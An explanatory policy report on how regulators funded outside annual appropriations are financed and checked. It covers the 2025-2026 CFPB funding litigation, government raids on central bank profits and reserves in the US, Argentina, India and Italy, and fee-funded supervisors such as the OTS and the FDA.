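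In July 2025 Republicans in Congress used reconciliation to lower *p* from 12 percent to 6.5 percent. Senate Republicans had first proposed a ceiling of zero, but the parliamentarian, who advises on Senate rules, concluded that reconciliation did not allow it. On the 2025 figures, the cut lowers the ceiling from $823 million to about $446 million, before any later adjustment for inflation. That is less than the $641.5 million the bureau drew in 2022.

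The formula has no minimum in dollars, which allowed Russell Vought to ask the Federal Reserve for $0 for April through June 2025. He made the request on February 8, the day after President Trump made him acting director, and said the bureau could run on its savings. Those savings allowed him to stop asking for money, although Justice Alito had worried in a dissent a year earlier that such savings made the bureau too independent of Congress.

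### The injunction of March 2025

The bureau's staff union sued on February 9, with several consumer and civil rights groups. Judge Amy Berman Jackson recounts the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). The government's lawyers told her that Vought was only making the bureau more efficient. After hearing witnesses, she found that the bureau's leaders were trying to close it completely. On March 28 she ordered them to preserve its staff, contracts and data until she decided the case. She also barred them from halting its work through a stop-work order, forced leave "or any other means", a phrase that became important nine months later.

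An appeals court suspended part of the injunction on April 11, and the bureau's leaders immediately started mass layoffs. Jackson blocked the layoffs a week later, and the appeals court then restored some of her original terms. In August a panel of appeals judges ruled against the whole injunction, but it stayed in force while the union asked the full court to rehear the case. In October Vought predicted in an interview that he would close the bureau within two or three months.

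### The argument that the money had run out

On November 10 the government told Jackson that the bureau would probably run out of money in early 2026 and that the Federal Reserve had none it could lawfully provide. Vought had asked for a legal opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose advice binds the executive branch. Dodd-Frank lets the bureau draw on the "combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System". The office's opinion, *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), concludes that "earnings" means profits, and that the Federal Reserve had none.

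Hal Scott, an emeritus professor at Harvard Law School, had made a similar argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2024, five days after the Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding. Companies the bureau was suing repeated it in court. Under its previous leadership, the bureau told judges that the argument was wrong.

The office began with dictionaries, several of which define a business's earnings as its revenue minus its costs. "Earnings per share", for example, means profit per share. Because Dodd-Frank is a financial law, the office gave most weight to how accountants use the word.

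But accountants measure profit in more than one way. A shop can subtract only what it paid for its goods, or it can also subtract rent and salaries. The office chose between these methods by comparing terms in federal law. Dodd-Frank refers to "revenues" elsewhere, while the Federal Reserve Act refers to "net earnings", meaning what is left after necessary expenses. The office reasoned that if each term has its own meaning, "earnings" must fall between the other two. It therefore subtracted the interest that the Federal Reserve pays, which it compared to a shop's cost of goods, but not the cost of running the system. Large commercial banks report a similar figure.

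Applied to the Federal Reserve's half-year accounts, the definition gives these results.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| Interest paid | −89.1 | −65.4 |
| **"Earnings" as the office defines them** | **−8.9** | **19.6** |
| Sent to the CFPB | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The office also thought Congress had good reasons to limit the bureau to profits. An early House bill would have given the bureau 10 percent of the Federal Reserve's total expenses without saying where the money would come from, but the final law named a source. Profits looked like a safe source in 2010 because the Federal Reserve had made money every year since 1915. Its profit in 2008, the weaker of the two crisis years, was 160 times the bureau's first full-year budget. The limit would also keep the central bank from adding to its losses to fund another agency.

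The last part of the opinion concerned Vought's duties. The law requires the Federal Reserve's Board to transfer the money, but does not expressly require the director to request it. The office concluded that a director who believed the source was empty had no duty to request money and should report the shortfall to Congress. Vought reported it on November 20. The government told Jackson it did not know whether Congress would provide any money.

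### Why three judges disagreed

Jackson rejected this reading in December 2025. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected it at greater length the following March, in a case brought by three nonprofit groups (*Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Davila pointed out that the same dictionaries also define earnings as wages or other money earned, with no deduction for costs. He thought this meaning suited the Federal Reserve better because the Fed does not exist to make a profit and can keep operating at a loss. In comparing terms, both sides had found examples in Dodd-Frank that helped them, but he got little guidance from either set.

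The office's measure of profit was harder to defend. It subtracts interest but not salaries, and the Federal Reserve does not report this figure in its annual statements or weekly balance sheets. The office acknowledged that neither side in the earlier cases seemed to have considered it. The Federal Reserve had kept paying the bureau throughout its own losses. Its chair, Jerome Powell, told senators in February 2025 that the Federal Reserve had studied the question carefully and was clearly still required to pay.

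Davila relied most on Congress's aim of giving the bureau steady funding after seeing other regulators run short. Under the office's reading, the bureau could lose its income during an economic upheaval, when consumers might need it most. The nonprofits also warned that the Federal Reserve might hesitate to raise interest rates if doing so would defund a separate agency. At early 2026 balances, the office's measure would turn negative if the Federal Reserve paid more than about 4.8 percent on the money it owes, as it did for most of 2023.

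The office answered the argument from purpose by saying that Congress may have wanted reliable funding and believed that profits would provide it. This is plausible. In 2010 the Federal Reserve had not lost money over a whole year since its earliest days, so Congress may have had no intention about losses at all. "Earnings" also usually means profit in business. But it is hard to believe that Congress meant a figure that the Federal Reserve did not publish, and harder still because the Federal Reserve had read the law the other way for years.

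Davila also asked who decides whether the Federal Reserve has earnings. He found nothing in the law that lets the head of the CFPB calculate another institution's income, and the government conceded that the Federal Reserve was best placed to do so. So even if "earnings" meant profits, Vought could have sent his request and let the Board respond.

### The court orders and the money

On December 17, 2025, the full appeals court set aside the August ruling, and on December 30 Jackson ruled on the funding. She objected to the government's phrase "a lapse in funding" because the government would be causing the shortage deliberately. Refusing to ask for money was one of the "other means" of stopping work that she had prohibited in March.

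On January 9, 2026, Vought asked for $145 million, and the Federal Reserve paid it. At that rate, the three remaining quarters of the fiscal year would cost $435 million, nearly all of the reduced ceiling. He made another request at the end of March.

Once money was arriving again, the government told judges in the other lawsuits that there was nothing left to decide, as Orrick's *CFPB and Fed argue funding dispute is moot* (2026) describes. It also said that the Federal Reserve had become profitable. Davila was not persuaded, because the government still defended its theory and would request money only in quarters when it thought the theory allowed it. On March 13 he declared the refusal to request money unlawful and ordered the bureau's leaders to keep making requests.

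The nonprofits could bring that case partly because Congress requires the bureau to publish information. They used its data on mortgage lending and consumer complaints, so they could show that closing the bureau would harm them. If a regulator works mostly in private, fewer people might be able to sue to protect it.

More than twenty states brought a third case in Oregon. On September 25, 2026, Judge Ann Aiken ruled that "combined earnings" means gross revenue, with no deduction for expenses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. She went further than Davila by finding that Vought had also violated the separation of powers. The docket listed no appeal as of November 10. All three rulings come from trial judges, so they do not bind other courts.

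Aiken's declaration requires the Federal Reserve to transfer whatever the bureau's director considers reasonably necessary, and Davila's order uses the same standard. Neither sets a figure, so a director who wants a small bureau can still request a small sum. A very low request might violate the law if it left the bureau unable to do work that Congress requires, but it would take another lawsuit to find out. *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) may therefore overstate the states' victory, since its title suggests that the bureau must receive a full budget.

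### Staff and enforcement

The bureau's leaders were trying to cut its staff at the same time. In June 2026 the appeals court refused to let them go ahead with a new layoff plan. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that the court upheld the March 2025 injunction and blocked the loss of nearly two-thirds of the workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* gives a narrower account, in which the court sent the trial judge a plan to review that would dismiss around half of the remaining staff.

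Both fractions could be right, judging by figures in GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, released on December 1, 2026. The plan would remove 1,152 full-time positions, or 67 percent, which implies a starting workforce of about 1,720. By July 2026, 679 people had retired or left voluntarily, almost 40 percent of the staff at the beginning of 2025. If the 1,152 positions include those departures, the bureau would dismiss about 470 of the roughly 1,040 people who remained.

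In July the bureau and its union agreed to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, and a judge approved the agreement (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Trump's nominee told senators he had an "open mind" about staffing (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). Vought's term ended on August 1, and his chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, took over as acting director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*).

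Enforcement fell much further than staffing. GAO found that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of financial firms and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. The bureau had started one new case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year before. It also stopped taking part in joint examinations with state regulators. The bureau told GAO that it made the changes to reduce the burden on firms and stay within its legal powers. A new administration is entitled to set different priorities, and some of the dropped cases may have been weak, but a fall from at least eight new cases a year to one is too large for these reasons to explain fully.

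The bureau did not answer GAO's questions about trends in supervision, and GAO warned that Congress and the public therefore had limited information about the effects.

### Would an annual budget have done better?

An annual appropriation would have protected the bureau better in one respect. Congress would have set the amount, Vought could not have stopped the money by declining to request it, and withholding it would have been an impoundment.

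In other respects, annual appropriations would have left the bureau worse off. Its money would have run out in October 2025, as other agencies' did, and its opponents could have demanded cuts in return for restoring it. Even when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, they lowered the ceiling on the bureau's funding but left the standing appropriation in place. The judges also enforced that law. A court can order an official to request money that Congress has already granted, but it cannot replace an appropriation that has expired.

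Jackson's order rescued the bureau only weeks before it expected to run out of savings. The order might not have come at all if the full appeals court had let the August ruling stand, or if she had worded her March injunction more narrowly. Without the lawsuits, the bureau would have run out of cash even though its standing appropriation was still law.

The courts preserved the bureau's legal powers, a source of money and about 60 percent of its staff, so a later director could rebuild it, but they did not make its leaders investigate anyone. Congress could have prevented the funding dispute by requiring the Federal Reserve to pay the bureau a minimum amount every quarter, whether or not the director asked for it. The director would still have decided which cases to bring.

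## Government claims on central bank profits and reserves

The CFPB nearly ran out of money because its own head stopped asking for it. Central banks more often have the opposite problem, since they hold so much that governments want a share. Most central banks hand over their yearly profits without objecting. Disputes start when a government wants money the bank saved in earlier years, or assets it holds for another purpose.

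### Four things a government can ask for

The accounts of an imaginary central bank, in billions, show why it matters which money the government takes.

| What the bank owns | | What it owes, and what is left over | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (bought for 10) | 30 | Banknotes | 50 |
| Foreign bonds | 30 | Deposits of commercial banks | 20 |
| Domestic government bonds | 40 | Revaluation account | 20 |
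| | | Capital | 8 |
| | | This year's profit | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

The annual profit of 2 is the easiest to pay out, because the bank has already received it as interest and still has capital of 8 to absorb losses.

The capital is profit that the bank kept in earlier years. If the government takes 5 of it as well, the bank must sell bonds or create the money by adding 5 to the deposits that commercial banks hold with it. Either way, its later profits fall, because it earns less interest or pays more. It also has only 3 of capital left to cover a loss.

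A revaluation gain is a rise in the price of something the bank still owns. The gold cost 10 and is now worth 30, but nobody has paid the bank the extra 20. To hand that gain to the government, the bank would have to sell two-thirds of its gold or create 20 of new money. Creating the money would double commercial banks' deposits and could raise inflation. If the gold price then halved, the bank's loss of 15 would be nearly twice its original capital.

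Foreign reserves (here, the gold and foreign bonds) are assets, not profits. A central bank sells them to support its currency or to supply foreign money in a crisis. If a government took foreign bonds worth 15 and gave nothing in return, the loss would wipe out the bank's capital and profit. If it gave a written promise to repay 15, the accounts would still balance, but in a crisis the bank would hold a promise from its own government instead of foreign bonds it could sell.

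These sums can differ greatly. In 2025 the Bank of Italy's gold rose in value by €91 billion, while the bank's net profit was €1.7 billion. In his *Address* to shareholders, Governor Panetta (2026) said that the gold gain stays in a revaluation account, where it can absorb a later fall in the gold price.

### Whose money it is

A central bank profits from the right to issue money, which the state gave it, so finance ministries regard its savings as public money. The Government of Argentina's *Decreto Nº 2010/2009* (2009) makes this case in unusual detail. The central bank's foreign reserves had grown from $8.2 billion in early 2003 to $47.5 billion, and by the end of 2009 they earned less than 0.5 percent a year. The decree cites studies that put the cost of holding too many reserves at about 1 percent of national income. It adds that these large reserves had not helped the Treasury borrow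 abroad during the financial crisis.

Central bankers reply that the government gains much less than it appears to. In a 2018 speech, *On the Importance of Independent Regulatory Institutions*, Viral Acharya, then a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, quoted Rakesh Mohan, an earlier deputy governor. Mohan argued that taking a central bank's capital brings in no new revenue over time, because the bank later pays the government less. He also pointed out that 43 of 108 central banks had lost money in at least one year between 1984 and 2005. A government can promise to replace lost capital, but it may be short of money itself when the bank needs help.

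The Federal Reserve kept operating despite its recent losses, but buffers matter more in countries that have debts in foreign currency or where people already doubt their own currency. Governments in those countries are often the most tempted to take the buffers.

### Paying for American roads

Federal fuel taxes have not covered highway spending since 2008, and in 2015 Congress needed about $70 billion to support the FAST Act, a five-year transport law, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress took most of it from the Federal Reserve. The act capped the Reserve Banks' surplus, then $29 billion, at $10 billion. The Federal Reserve transferred the excess $19.3 billion to the Treasury on December 28, according to AASHTO Journal's *Fed Transfers $19.3B in Initial FAST Act Payment* (2016).

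Congress counted much more than that toward the cost of the law. A table from the Eno Center for Transportation (2023) lists $53.3 billion over ten years from the cap, presumably because the Reserve Banks would otherwise have kept adding to their surplus. It lists another $6.9 billion from a cut in dividends to member banks. Together the two measures made up four-fifths of the savings and revenue that Congress claimed for the act.

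Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the plan set a "bad precedent" and infringed on the central bank's independence, according to Roll Call's *Congress Raids Fed's Surplus for Highway Funding* (2015). Her predecessor, Ben Bernanke, called it a budgetary "sleight-of-hand", a phrase that the Heritage Foundation's *Going Nowhere FAST* quotes with approval. If the Reserve Banks raised the $19.3 billion by selling bonds that paid 2.5 percent, they would give up about $480 million a year in interest, nearly all of which would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. The plan gave the Treasury cash sooner but would reduce what it received later, so it was not a new source of money for roads.

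Bernanke's complaint has held up better than Yellen's, because Congress did more harm to honest budgeting than to the Federal Reserve. Congress did use the precedent in later laws, which lowered the cap to its present $6.785 billion. But the whole $29 billion would have covered only about an eighth of the Federal Reserve's accumulated losses in 2026, and the Fed kept operating without that money.

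### Argentina's reserves and its governor

Argentina's government wanted foreign reserves, which a central bank cannot create. On December 14, 2009, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered the central bank to transfer $6.569 billion to a new Bicentennial Fund. The fund would pay $2.187 billion to international lenders and $4.382 billion to private bondholders. In return, the bank would get a ten-year Treasury bill that it could not sell. The bill would pay no more interest than the reserves had earned, and at most a standard interbank rate minus one percentage point.

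She used a decree of need and urgency, which a president may issue only when Congress cannot act in time. Such a decree stays in force unless both chambers reject it, so inaction by Congress favored her. The government had paid the IMF $9.53 billion from reserves in 2006, but Congress had ratified the decree authorizing that payment before any money moved, according to the law firm Marval's *Use of the Central Bank reserves in Argentina* (2010).

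The bank's governor, Martín Redrado, refused to transfer the money. Argentina had defaulted on its debts in 2001, and some bondholders were still suing in New York. Redrado warned that if the bank obeyed the president, these creditors could argue that it was an arm of the government and seize its assets. That January a New York judge froze the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

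The president fired Redrado by a second decree on January 7. The bank's charter required her to get a recommendation from a congressional committee first, but the decree said that Congress was in recess and that the recommendation was not binding (Stabroek News, *Argentine president fires central bank chief*, 2010). The next day, Judge María José Sarmiento reinstated him and blocked the fund until Congress could consider it (MercoPress, 2010). Redrado resigned on January 29.

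On March 1 the president repealed the original decree and replaced it with two others that took the same sums for the same purposes. She announced them in her speech opening the new session of Congress, which made it hard to claim that Congress could not meet. The central bank, under new leadership, immediately transferred the $4.382 billion for bondholders. Another judge froze the money, but an appeals court released it on March 30, reasoning that the original lawsuit had ended when the president repealed the decree it challenged, according to Marval. The courts had delayed the transfer by about three months.

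Acharya says Argentina's borrowing costs rose by about 2.5 percentage points within a month of Redrado's resignation. Investors' worries about Greece that winter may have caused some of the increase.

The bank kept accepting Treasury bills that it could not sell. In 2025 the Treasury used $12 billion from an IMF loan to buy some of them back (La Nación, *El Gobierno le giró US$12.000 millones al Banco Central*). These buybacks contributed to a record profit for the bank, which made 24.4 trillion pesos available to the Treasury in May 2026 (BCRA, *Financial Statements 2025*, 2026). The Treasury planned to use 18.4 trillion of that to cancel more bills, with a face value of about $21.7 billion (El Cronista, *El Tesoro le comprará letras intransferibles al BCRA*). The government would therefore repay part of its debt to the bank with the bank's own profits, and the bank would get no dollars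 back.

### India's formula

In August 2018 an Indian news agency reported that the government believed the Reserve Bank of India had 3.6 trillion rupees more capital than it needed, and that the government wanted the money. An election was due the following spring. The government was also pressing the bank to relax lending limits on weak state-owned banks, and it threatened to use a legal power over the Reserve Bank that no government had used before, according to NDTV's *The Last Days of Urjit Patel, A Central Banker Under Fire* (2018). Acharya began a speech that October by describing Redrado's resignation.

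On November 19, after a nine-hour meeting, the Reserve Bank's board agreed to set up a committee on how much capital the bank should hold. The two sides still had to choose its members, and the Institute of South Asian Studies' *Heavy Government Hand Likely Forcing RBI Governor Out* (2018) argued that this choice would decide the result. The governor, Urjit Patel, resigned on December 10, nine months before his term ended, and cited personal reasons. The dispute over bank lending was at least as bitter, so the government's claim on the surplus may not have been why he resigned. His successor, Shaktikanta Das, had been a senior finance ministry official.

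The committee, led by former governor Bimal Jalan, separated the bank's realized equity, built mostly from past profits, from its revaluation gains. It ruled out paying the gains to the government. It recommended holding a buffer of realized equity equal to 5.5 to 6.5 percent of the balance sheet. The government would get the whole year's profit unless the buffer was too small, in which case the bank would refill it first.

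The bank then had realized equity of 6.8 percent. Keeping 6.5 percent would have released 116 billion rupees, but in August 2019 the board chose to keep the minimum of 5.5 percent, which released 526 billion. The year's profit of 1.23 trillion brought the total transfer to a record 1.76 trillion rupees (about $25 billion), according to the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Central Board accepts Bimal Jalan Committee recommendations* (2019).

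Mohan, who had warned against a raid the year before, served on the committee and denied that the transfer was one (BloombergQuint's *The Transfer Of Surplus Is Not A Raid On RBI's Balance Sheet*). He seems mostly right, because only 526 billion rupees came from savings, about a seventh of what the government had reportedly wanted. But the board picked the level that gave the government the most, under a governor whom the government had just appointed.

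Later payouts were larger still, rising from 0.87 trillion rupees for the year to March 2023 to 2.1 trillion, 2.69 trillion and then 2.87 trillion for the year to March 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Reserve Bank of India approved a record ₹2.86 lakh crore surplus transfer*. The buffer must now be between 4.5 and 7.5 percent. The board set it at 7.5 percent in 2025 and lowered it to 6.5 percent in 2026, according to BasisPoint Insight's *RBI to Transfer Record ₹2.87 Trillion Surplus To Govt* (2026).

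On a balance sheet of 92 trillion rupees, each percentage point of buffer equals 920 billion rupees. Keeping the buffer at 7.5 percent would have cut the 2026 payout by almost a third. The difference between the top and bottom of the range is 2.76 trillion rupees, nearly as much as the payout itself. The board that sets the buffer includes a finance ministry official.

### Italy's gold

The Bank of Italy holds about 2,450 tonnes of gold, the world's third-largest gold reserve, worth more than €250 billion. In late 2025, members of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy, proposed a clause in the 2026 budget stating that the gold belongs to the Italian people. The party said it wanted to keep the central bank's foreign shareholders from claiming rights over the gold, according to Reuters' *Foreign entities should have no rights on Italy's gold reserves* (2025). Critics feared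 that a government would later try to sell the gold.

Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, a former member of the European Central Bank's executive board, counts this as the third Italian attempt to claim the gold in twenty years. Parliament passed a law in 2005 that no government carried out, and a proposal in 2019 failed. In *Why Governments Cannot Seize Central Bank Gold* (2025), he calculates that taking the gold without the matching debts would cost the Bank of Italy about 20 percent of its assets, more than its capital. If the Treasury bought the gold at market value instead, public debt would rise by roughly 10 percent of national income.

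The European Central Bank twice asked Italy to reconsider its plans for the gold. In its second opinion, on a revised text, the ECB complained that the government had not explained the changes, Pinol reported in *ECB Invites Rome To Reconsider Revised Gold Plans*. The law of December 30, 2025 still says that the gold belongs to the Italian people, but it preserves the Bank of Italy's responsibilities under the European treaties. Panetta says the law changes neither the accounts nor the Bank of Italy's role in holding the gold.

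Law professors Francesco Capriglione and Marco Sepe warn, however, in *Ambiguities and legal implications of the gold standard* (Il Sole 24 Ore) that a future government could treat the reserves as "family jewels" to use in an emergency. The treaties would still be an obstacle, and Italy's parliament cannot change them by itself.

### Fixing the payout in advance

With a payout rule, a central bank governor doesn't have to negotiate with the finance ministry every year while also setting interest rates and supervising state-owned banks. India's dispute shows how easily these issues get negotiated together. Yearly bargaining is more flexible, since a government facing a war or a recession may need money more than the central bank does. But a government that can still borrow can raise the money that way, and legislators can see what it borrows.

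A rule can also be too rigid. The American rule let the Reserve Banks save very little from profitable years. This did no lasting harm only because they can create money. The Bank of Italy saved more and drew over €11 billion from its risk provision to cover losses in 2023 and 2024. It has more discretion over what it saves, but it still paid the state €1.27 billion from its 2025 profit.

How well a rule protects the money depends on who can change it. Congress could lower the American cap by ordinary law, and Argentina's president got around the central bank's charter by decree. European treaties are much harder to change, which would be a drawback if a central bank kept far more than it needed.

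Any state body with large earnings needs protection from a government that wants to spend its savings, but the legislature also needs a limit on how much the body can save. A law could let the body keep realized profits up to a ceiling based on its likely losses and send the rest to the treasury, where spending it would require an appropriation. The law could also forbid payouts from unrealized gains, which would be tempting for any state AI company whose shares or chips rose in price. It could also stop the government from taking the body's cash in exchange for government promises to pay. The ceiling should probably be higher relative to costs for bodies other than central banks, because they cannot create money to cover a loss.

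## Fees, spending caps and audits as substitutes for an annual budget

Unlike central banks, few regulators own assets that earn money. Regulators funded outside the annual budget process mostly charge the firms they supervise. *Who pays for banking supervision?*, a study of 90 bank supervisors, found that central banks were more likely to fund supervision with public money, while separate financial authorities were more likely to charge the banks. Fees spare taxpayers the cost, but they make a regulator's income depend on firms it may have to punish. They can also remove the yearly budget vote, in which case something else has to limit the regulator's spending and check its work.

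### Fees that an agency keeps and fees that repay the Treasury

The Comptroller's office charges each national bank twice a year, mainly according to the bank's size, and spends the money without asking Congress. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects a small charge on sales of shares, but the law requires it to set the rate to bring in about as much as Congress has appropriated for the year. The SEC had collected enough by May 14, 2025, when it cut the charge from $27.80 per million dollars of sales to zero. If Congress had given the SEC half as much money, investors would have paid about half as much and the SEC would have had far fewer staff.

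The Federal Reserve charges the largest banks for the cost of supervising them, but it has to pass the money to the Treasury. Its own budget therefore gains nothing from pleasing the banks.

Congress can also take fees for other uses. The US Patent and Trademark Office has relied almost entirely on applicants' fees for its funding since the early 1990s, but it could spend only what Congress released each year. In many years Congress released less than the office collected, and the rest helped to pay for unrelated programs. By 2011 the diverted fees totaled roughly $1 billion. Meanwhile, the office had a backlog of about 700,000 unopened applications, so inventors waited years for the service they had paid for.

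A 2011 law put any excess fees into a reserve fund that only the patent office may use. But the office still needs Congress to release the money, and the across-the-board budget cuts of 2013 kept it from spending almost $150 million of that year's fees.

### Washington Mutual and its regulator

Until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, or thrifts, which specialize in home loans, and charged them fees based on their size, condition and complexity. The largest was Washington Mutual, which paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The OTS supervised about 765 thrifts in 2009, so Washington Mutual paid more than a hundred times as much as the average thrift.

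A thrift could also leave the OTS by switching to another type of charter, since an American lender's charter determines its main regulator. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's biggest mortgage lender, moved from the Comptroller's office to the OTS. An agency that gains income when a lender arrives and loses it when a lender leaves has an incentive to be lenient.

The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* recounts that OTS examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but that the agency took no formal enforcement action. OTS also resisted closer scrutiny by the FDIC, which insured the bank's deposits. Examiners had inspected the bank extensively, spending more than 100,000 hours on it according to the Cato Institute. In September 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure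 in American history.

InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reported that Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, called the fees a "clear conflict of interest". The findings of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations are more cautious. They describe a demoralized agency whose managers disliked formal enforcement and treated banks as "constituents". Fees may have produced that attitude, but there is reason to doubt that they were the only cause. The OTS charged weak banks higher fees, which should have rewarded it for lowering their ratings. It was also lenient with IndyMac, a thrift about a tenth of Washington Mutual's size. In May 2008 it let IndyMac count $18 million of new capital as if the money had arrived by the end of March, which made the bank look healthier than it was.

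Better evidence comes from what happened after Congress abolished the OTS in 2011 and moved its banks to the Comptroller's office and the FDIC. *The death of a regulator*, by João Granja and Christian Leuz, finds that supervision of those banks became stricter and that they then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent. Both new regulators are also funded by charges to banks, so a regulator can evidently collect fees without being lax.

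The more likely danger is a large payer that can leave. The Dodd-Frank Act addressed part of this by generally stopping a bank under a serious enforcement order from switching regulators. An agency with only three or four payers would be harder to protect, since each would provide a larger share of its income than Washington Mutual ever provided to its regulator.

### Studies of who pays and who is lenient

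The most direct study of the question is Kisin and Manela's *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014), which uses differences in the fees that American banks pay. It reports that regulators were more lenient toward banks that paid more. The paper deserves limited weight because no journal had published it more than ten years later, and Manela's *Working papers* page lists it under "Not so working papers".

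*Inconsistent Regulators*, by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, has a stronger design. State and federal examiners take turns supervising many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faces both, and neither the bank nor the examiners choose when. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures.

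State banking departments usually charge the banks they supervise, while the federal examiners in this study do not, so the results fit the theory that payers gain influence. They also fit other theories, such as that state officials go easy on a struggling bank because its closure would hurt local businesses. An early version of the study gave capture as a partial explanation, but the version published in 2014 put more weight on concern for the local economy and found no sign that examiners were seeking jobs at banks.

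According to the University of Missouri's *Banks can choose their own regulators*, Karen Schnatterly and her colleagues found that many new banks pick the strictest federal regulator to improve their reputation. The researchers warn that this choice can create an appearance of oversight that may not exist. The finding is also weak evidence about established lenders that want to take more risk, which was the problem at Washington Mutual.

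### Fees for reviewing new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful contrast because a drug company cannot choose another American regulator. In the early 1990s the agency had too few reviewers, and companies waited years for decisions. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees. In fiscal year 2025 an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million, on top of an annual fee of just over $400,000, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* (2025). ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023) puts fees at 46 percent of the agency's budget in 2022 and 66 percent of its budget for human drugs.

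Congress kept a good deal of control over the drug fees. The FDA can collect and spend them only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding at or above its 1997 level, adjusted upward, and specifies the fee amounts in its spending laws. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of its ordinary funding on drug reviews. The fees therefore add to the annual budget and cannot easily replace it.

The power to charge also expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over fees and performance goals, such as how quickly it will finish reviews. The American Action Forum's *Primer* credits these agreements with faster and more predictable decisions. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank that takes no money from drug companies, calls for changes to the negotiations in its *NCHR Written Comments on the Reauthorization of PDUFA* (2025) and would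 prefer Congress to pay for the work.

A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee does not buy approval. The companies that pay can influence how quickly the FDA reviews drugs, and faster reviews have brought both benefits and possible harm. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to later leave the market for safety reasons or need a serious warning. FDA staff disputed some of their data.

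The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues published an estimate of the overall effect in the same year. They calculated that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while the drugs that the FDA later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Even the lowest estimate of years saved is two and a half times the highest estimate of years lost. The estimate of years lost may leave out some harm, because a drug can hurt people and stay on the market. The benefit came from hiring reviewers, which Congress could have paid for with taxes.

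In practice Congress might not have done so. Yale researchers quoted by RAPS want to reform the fees but keep them, because the FDA has had large layoffs and faces proposals to cut its ordinary funding. The current law expires on September 30, 2027. BIO (2026), which represents biotechnology companies, warns that earlier deadlines led the agency to prepare layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers. An industry that pays for a regulator can thus become its ally in a budget fight, which helps as long as the two want the same thing.

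### Who checks agencies that skip the annual vote

Zaring (2023) argues that American bank regulators escape the outside checks that other agencies face. The law does replace the annual budget vote with other checks, but these differ between bodies.

| | Federal Reserve | CFPB | FDIC | Comptroller's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the budget | Its Board of Governors | Its director | Its board of directors | The comptroller |
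| Legal cap | None | A ceiling on its yearly draw from the Federal Reserve | None | None |
| Who audits the accounts | An outside accounting firm | GAO | GAO | An outside firm, under the Treasury's inspector general |
| Who reviews performance | GAO, with exceptions, and an inspector general | GAO and the Federal Reserve's inspector general | GAO and its own inspector general | GAO and the Treasury's inspector general |
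| Who must testify | The chair and the vice chair for supervision, twice a year | The director, twice a year | The chair, when a committee asks | The comptroller, when a committee asks |

Only the CFPB has a cap, so Congress knows in advance the most the bureau could cost. But a cap doesn't control how an agency spends the money within it, and a cap that suits ordinary years may be far too low in a crisis.

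*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) gives some idea of the harm a shortage of supervisors can cause. It examines the hours that Federal Reserve staff spent on each bank. Troubled banks get more attention, which can make supervision look harmful, so the study uses differences in hours that did not depend on a bank's own condition. For example, a bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need more. The study estimates that doubling the hours at a bank lowers its chance of severe trouble in the next year from 5.3 percent to about 3 percent.

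The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half after the 2008 crisis. If it had employed those extra people in 2007, bank distress during and just after the crisis would have been about 10 percent lower, according to the same model. Two of the researchers behind the model worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which would benefit from the conclusion that supervisors need more money. A cap that rises only with inflation leaves no room for a real increase of half unless the agency starts well below it, but the Federal Reserve hired too late even though it had no cap.

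In agencies that set their own fees, the main pressure to spend less comes from the firms that pay them. These firms complain about high charges, and some can threaten to leave, as Washington Mutual could have done. This pressure restrains the budget, but it may also weaken supervision.

### Who inspects the inspectors

An inspector general is an official inside an agency who investigates fraud, waste and poor performance, and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. The value of this oversight depends on who can appoint, pay and fire the inspector.

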